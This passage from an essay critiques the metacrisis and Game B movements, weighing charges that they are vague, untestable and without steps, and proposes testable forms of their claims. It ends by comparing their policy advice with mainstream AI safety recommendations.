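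Rutt had a good reply to such critics. He told Denizen that the Proto-B movement has no formula and that its present theories are certainly wrong in part, so he wanted many different communities to test them. He was wary even of the word "design" because it suggested to him an engineer working from drawings. Members would be free to join and leave. His approach fits Scott's advice to take small steps, prefer reversible changes and expect surprises. The Tanzanian case is still a warning about what believers may do when too few people join, but Game B has no state that could force people to join.

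The criticism applies more strongly to Schmachtenberger. He told Rutt that an adequate blueprint must come first, because a change in society's basic principles cannot begin from the present system. *Towards Game B*, an early draft by a sympathizer, says the new order is "yet to be invented" and proposes to start from Schmachtenberger's requirements. Even if only volunteers tried the blueprint, it would have to be right about far more things at once than any reform on Rutt's list.

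His defenders can answer that trial and error works only when people survive their errors, and that they may not survive the first serious mistake with engineered viruses or advanced AI. Popper's method does have this limit, which is a strong reason to test such technologies before release, delay them and restrict who may use them. Those are all piecemeal measures. The limit is a weaker reason to adopt a new civilization, because people would also have to learn to run one by trial and error.

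## The charge that the view is vague

Critics doubt that people using the metacrisis view could tell when they had made an error, which they must do to learn by trial and error. They complain that its terms keep changing meaning, that it makes no predictions that could turn out wrong, that it does not rank the risks, that its ideas exist mostly in long conversations, and that its remedy has no steps. A view can have one of these faults without the others. For example, it can describe a problem precisely without saying how to solve it.

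Many of the complaints come from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In January 2023 one asked the others online why they paid so little attention to Schmachtenberger, who also works on existential risk. Some replied that they had barely looked at his work. Others gave reasons, and more reasons followed in 2025, when a sympathizer published a fictional dialogue in which a colleague makes the case for the metacrisis to an AI safety researcher.

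### What the words mean

The anthropologist Christopher Kavanagh and the psychologist Matthew Browne host a podcast about popular online thinkers. In Decoding the Gurus' *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall* (2022), they analyze a conversation in which the three men spent 2 hours and 40 minutes on what sensemaking is. The episode notes compare defining the term to stapling a jellyfish to a wall, since according to Hall you cannot simply tell someone what it means. Hall took a similar approach to defining Game B.

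*Language as muzak*, a blog post from Dave Snowden's consulting firm, The Cynefin Co, objects that Rebel Wisdom took up the word "sensemaking" without mentioning the existing research on it, so that the word comes to mean whatever the speaker wants to talk about. The post does not name Schmachtenberger, but Rebel Wisdom made his films on sensemaking.

Proponents admit part of the charge, and *Metacrisis* acknowledges that the many versions of the idea have caused confusion. In 2022, for example, Zak Stein located the metacrisis in education. In a 2024 book with two co-authors, he traced it to a "global intimacy disorder," in which people treat each other and nature as mere instruments. New versions keep appearing. Nørgaard, Hedlund and Meglin (2025), in *Mapping an Ecology of Integrative Approaches to Addressing the Meta-Crisis*, describe interrelated crises of four kinds: eco-social, ethical,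 epistemic and existential. In an academic paper, Bradley calls the metacrisis a crisis of "time deprived of care." These definitions may be compatible, but they would lead reformers to work on very different problems.

A word that changes meaning within one argument weakens the view more than a disagreement between authors does. A reader of the 2025 dialogue noticed that it uses "culture" in two senses. At first, culture means the deep assumptions behind modern society, which makes it a plausible root cause. Later it means tastes and internet jokes, which change within months, so cultural change looks achievable. The argument needs something that is both deep and quick to change, and neither sense of "culture" fits.

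Proponents can avoid the problem by keeping to one version, as Jonah does by relying mainly on Schmachtenberger's account of AI. Critics should then judge that version, and not hold Schmachtenberger responsible for Stein's or Bradley's.

### Predictions and rankings

In the 2023 discussion, no one said outright that the view predicts nothing. The closest remark was about Game B. One participant was 90 percent confident that it was unnecessarily vague and 85 percent confident that it lacked "tangible feedback loops," meaning results that would show whether it was working. A supporter conceded that many metacrisis projects have no clear measure of success. One of his own projects aimed to make the media tell the truth, and he did not know how to measure that.

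Another supporter called the metacrisis a powerfully predictive model. When someone pressed him for numbers, he put the chance that civilization would permanently lose its advanced capacities at 50 percent within 30 years, 80 percent within 50 and 95 percent within 100.

Evidence could count against this forecast, but only slowly. A 50 percent chance of collapse within 30 years is about 2.3 percent a year, which leaves a 79 percent chance of getting through the first ten years. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, that chance is 99 percent. If someone started out thinking the two forecasts equally likely, then after ten years without a collapse they would still give the higher-risk forecast a 44 percent chance. The forecast also does not test the claim about shared causes, because civilization could collapse for several unrelated reasons.

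The dialogue's author answered critics by comparing effective altruism to analytic philosophy, which looks for proof, and metacrisis thinking to continental philosophy, in which something is true because it feels true. The author thinks people need both. Feelings can suggest what to investigate. For instance, the author feels tense when arguing online, which is some reason to ask whether social media harms teenagers. But when two people have opposite feelings about whether modern life is getting worse, they need a measurement to settle the question.

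A reader of the dialogue worried that discussing all the threats under one name makes them seem equally serious, when that looked less and less true as AI advanced. Jonah points out that Schmachtenberger does treat AI as an especially prominent risk. Metacrisis theorists can also reply that ranking each risk on its own is misleading. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century if the great powers stay at peace, and a 20 percent chance if they go to war. Suppose also that such a war has a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it does, a 1 percent chance of being an existential catastrophe itself. War then adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk directly and about 1 point by making an AI catastrophe more likely.

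This is a good argument for studying the connections between risks, but it also shows that a ranking can include them. In *The Precipice*, Ord does this by treating great-power war as a risk factor, and he suggests that it may contribute more to existential risk than most single risks do. One participant in the 2023 discussion knew of no thorough study of how work on the metacrisis should differ from work on separate risks, and thought one would be valuable.

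### Conversations and papers

Several effective altruists said in 2023 that they had looked for a solid written introduction and found mostly videos and blog posts. One of them said they probably wouldn't watch the videos even if they were good. That impatience isn't an argument against the view, but a listener has more trouble than a reader checking whether a conclusion follows from something said an hour earlier.

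Kavanagh told Clearer Thinking that the new online gurus reminded him of charismatic figures he knew from studying conspiracy communities. He was talking about gurus in general, and he had some sympathy with their complaints about academic groupthink. His comparison is a reason to check such speakers carefully, but it is not evidence that any particular claim Schmachtenberger makes is false. Kavanagh and Browne also let the people they criticize answer, as Jamie Wheal, a writer and one of the three men in the sensemaking conversation, did in Decoding the Gurus' *Guru Right to Reply with Jamie Wheal* (2022).

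According to *Metacrisis*, Hagens has published a peer-reviewed article on his superorganism theory, and Nicholas Hedlund wrote a doctoral thesis on the metacrisis at University College London. Neither work tests Schmachtenberger's generator functions.

An argument can be precise without peer review. Christiano and Critch published their scenarios of AI disaster as online posts, but they wrote down their premises, so each could identify the step he disputed. People in the metacrisis movement have seen the need for something similar. An undated proposal by CES, a planned research community for "civilisation design," includes a forum, a wiki and a factbook, but CES was still a concept looking for collaborators.

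### A remedy without steps

The podcast episode *Metacrisis Debate* discusses whether the concept is too vague to offer clear, actionable solutions. In 2023, one effective altruist, who had not finished the video under discussion, said more bluntly that if Schmachtenberger had great proposals, he should lead with them. The same person raised the more serious difficulty that reforming institutions requires working institutions, and the diagnosis is that most of them don't work. They recommended finding the organizations that still function and helping them grow.

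Another participant skimmed the Consilience Project's essay on technology and values and found most of the analysis clear, but thought its remedy, studying a technology's indirect effects while designing it, was too optimistic. People have usually predicted such effects wrongly, and they don't even agree about the current effects of social media.

A reader of the 2025 dialogue listed four things that "solving the metacrisis" might mean: combining reforms that strengthen each other, such as citizens' assemblies and a basic income; changing how people relate to themselves and others, for example through meditation; looking for plans that satisfy very different philosophies at once; or spreading better habits of cooperation through books and workshops. The reader also doubted that one solution to many problems was more likely to exist than several specialized ones. If a remedy depends on five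 independent assumptions, each with a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only about 17 percent.

The characters in the dialogue score the metacrisis on three measures that effective altruists use, giving it 10 out of 10 for scale, 9 for neglectedness and 2 for tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). The usual method multiplies the three scores, so if tractability is really 0.2, the case for working on the problem is only a tenth as strong. Another reader asked how anyone could score tractability without knowing exactly what the problem was.

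Insiders have similar concerns. *Metacrisis* lists the precise form of practical action as an open question, and supporters of Game B have not agreed on how the transition would happen. In the discussion of Wilberg's talk, a college teacher wrote that "precision increases action leverage" and asked for working prototypes of the third attractor. He had introduced the subject to about two dozen colleagues in half an hour, using ten slides that deliberately left out "metacrisis," "polycrisis" and "Moloch." People can apparently discuss the ideas without the special vocabulary, and probably with less confusion.

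### Whether it is too early to ask for more

Defenders often reply that people should state a problem and the criteria for a solution before they propose one. This is reasonable if the criteria exclude something. The requirements for a third attractor exclude both an unrestricted market in dangerous viruses and a single AI developer that is accountable to nobody. They are less useful for choosing between two proposals that each meet some of the requirements, which is the choice governments usually face.

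Jonah adds that metacrisis theory is still early-stage and fluid. Defenders can point out that "alignment" was also a loose term for years. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues made the subject more definite by describing five research problems, using a cleaning robot as the example. One problem was how to keep the robot from knocking over a vase when doing so would let it clean faster. In 2018 Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, which separated bad intentions from incompetence. People still argue about what the word means, but researchers could design experiments without settling that.

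The view's youth is a weak excuse for its vagueness, however. Slides by Wilberg date both Schmachtenberger's work on the metacrisis and the field of AI governance to about 2018. Since then, AI governance researchers have proposed draft treaties, limits on computing power and rules for inspections. They have had much more money and many more people, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but an example as simple as the robot and the vase requires little of either.

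### Five claims that evidence could count against

Proponents could answer much of the criticism by saying in advance what would change their minds. The table rewrites five of their claims so that evidence could count against them.

| Claim | Testable form | Observation that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared causes | When rivalry eases, several catastrophic risks fall together | Rivalry eases for ten years and only one risk falls |
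| The AI trap | Leading developers hold back for long only if rules also bind their main rivals | A leader holds back alone for a year and keeps its position, or rules bind everyone and developers still cut corners |
| The multiplier effect | As AI improves, the power to do harm grows faster than the power to prevent it | Attacks succeed less often and do less damage as AI improves |
| Declining sensemaking | People judge important public questions less accurately than before | Accuracy holds steady or rises over several surveys |
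| Failure of piecemeal reform | Most remedies for one danger add as much harm elsewhere as they remove | Most remedies in a sample chosen beforehand reduce total harm |

Proponents could make the claim about shared causes more precise by committing to a value for c, the share of a risk that would disappear if rivalry did. If rivalry fell by half and a risk fell by 30 percent, c would be about 0.6, assuming the two move in proportion. Calling the risks symptoms of rivalry implies that c is close to 1 for all of them, while calling rivalry a risk factor implies only that c is above zero.

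The end of the Cold War was a rough test of the claim that rivalry drives many global risks. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell by about half between 1986 and 2000, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than a tenth during the 1990s. A defender can fairly answer that rivalry between companies continued, but only if they say beforehand which rivalry drives which risk, because otherwise any result would fit the theory.

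The test of the AI trap must also be one that the view could fail. If someone treats every race as proof of a trap and every pause as publicity, no evidence could count against their claim. The one-year threshold is arbitrary, but Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to show whether the trap exists.

Losses from hacking could rise simply because more business moves online, so researchers testing the multiplier effect would have to adjust for that growth, preferably by measuring losses per dollar of online business. Even a reassuring trend would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster such as an engineered pandemic, so researchers would still need new laboratory trials with novices and with trained biologists.

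A survey of sensemaking could combine factual questions with forecasts that researchers can check later, and keep the difficulty the same each time. Participants should be allowed to use search engines and chatbots, because the survey is meant to measure how well people can find things out, not how much they remember. If accuracy fell mainly among those who relied most on chatbots, that would support Schmachtenberger's worry about AI, although researchers would have to rule out other differences between the groups.

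The claim about piecemeal reform depends heavily on the choice of cases. Critics often cite the ozone treaty, while *Reality Check* emphasizes disappointments. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of international treaties and concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. That supports pessimism about ordinary diplomacy, but they also found that enforcement, itself a piecemeal improvement, could make treaties more effective. They examined only whether treaties achieved their aims, so their review doesn't test the stronger claim that piecemeal reforms create equal harm elsewhere.

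### Advice for the coming year

A view that guides action should change what somebody does. No proponent seems to have published a list of tasks for the coming year, so the table's entries for the metacrisis view are inferences from Schmachtenberger's remarks and the priorities that Jonah draws from them. Mainstream AI safety researchers also disagree with each other, especially about whether to slow or stop AI development.

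| Who and what | Metacrisis view | Mainstream AI safety | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: pace | Slow down and seek limits that bind rivals | Slow down or prepare to, and seek common limits | Mostly the same |
| Laboratory: products | Study effects on users' values and habits, and stop competing for attention | Test mainly for misuse and loss of control | Different |
| Laboratory: technical safety | None | Monitor AI agents, secure models against theft and test for deception | No metacrisis advice |
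| Government: rival states | Negotiate limits that each side can verify | Negotiate limits that each side can verify | Same |
| Government: safety agencies | Guard equally against catastrophe and oppression | Guard mainly against catastrophe, with some work on abuse of power | Different |
| Government: rules for models | None | Decide which models need testing, and require reports of incidents | No metacrisis advice |
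| Funder: research | Links between risks, tools for public deliberation, education | Alignment, testing, verification, training for specialists | Different |
| Funder: dividing a budget | None | Compare scale, neglectedness and tractability | No metacrisis advice |

On the pace of AI development and rival states, the metacrisis view adds a reason to act but no new action. For example, a laboratory that already wants binding limits can ask for them without believing in generator functions.

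The difference is useful when a government sets up a safety agency, such as an AI inspectorate. A mainstream adviser might first ask whether inspectors could detect a dangerous training run. An adviser equally worried about oppression would also ask who could dismiss the director and whether inspectors could pass private data to the police. Legislators can address both concerns in the same bill. The two groups are moving closer on this point. A 2025 essay addressed to effective altruists urged them to work on concentrated power and AI's effects on public debate, alongside traditional AI safety.

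The metacrisis view has least to offer on technical decisions. A theory of civilization will not help a security manager decide whether an AI agent may use the internet. Wilberg would not expect it to, since he places the theory in strategy research, which sets priorities, and not in work on government or company policy. But strategy research cannot replace either kind of policy work, so a laboratory or government that accepted the whole metacrisis view would still need mainstream researchers to tell it what to test.

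A funder can take the view seriously without committing its whole budget to it. By the end of the dialogue, the metacrisis advocate asks only that effective altruists include it among their ways of thinking. Small grants for the survey of sensemaking, or for a study of reforms chosen at random, would fit that request. The results would be useful whether or not they supported Schmachtenberger's view.
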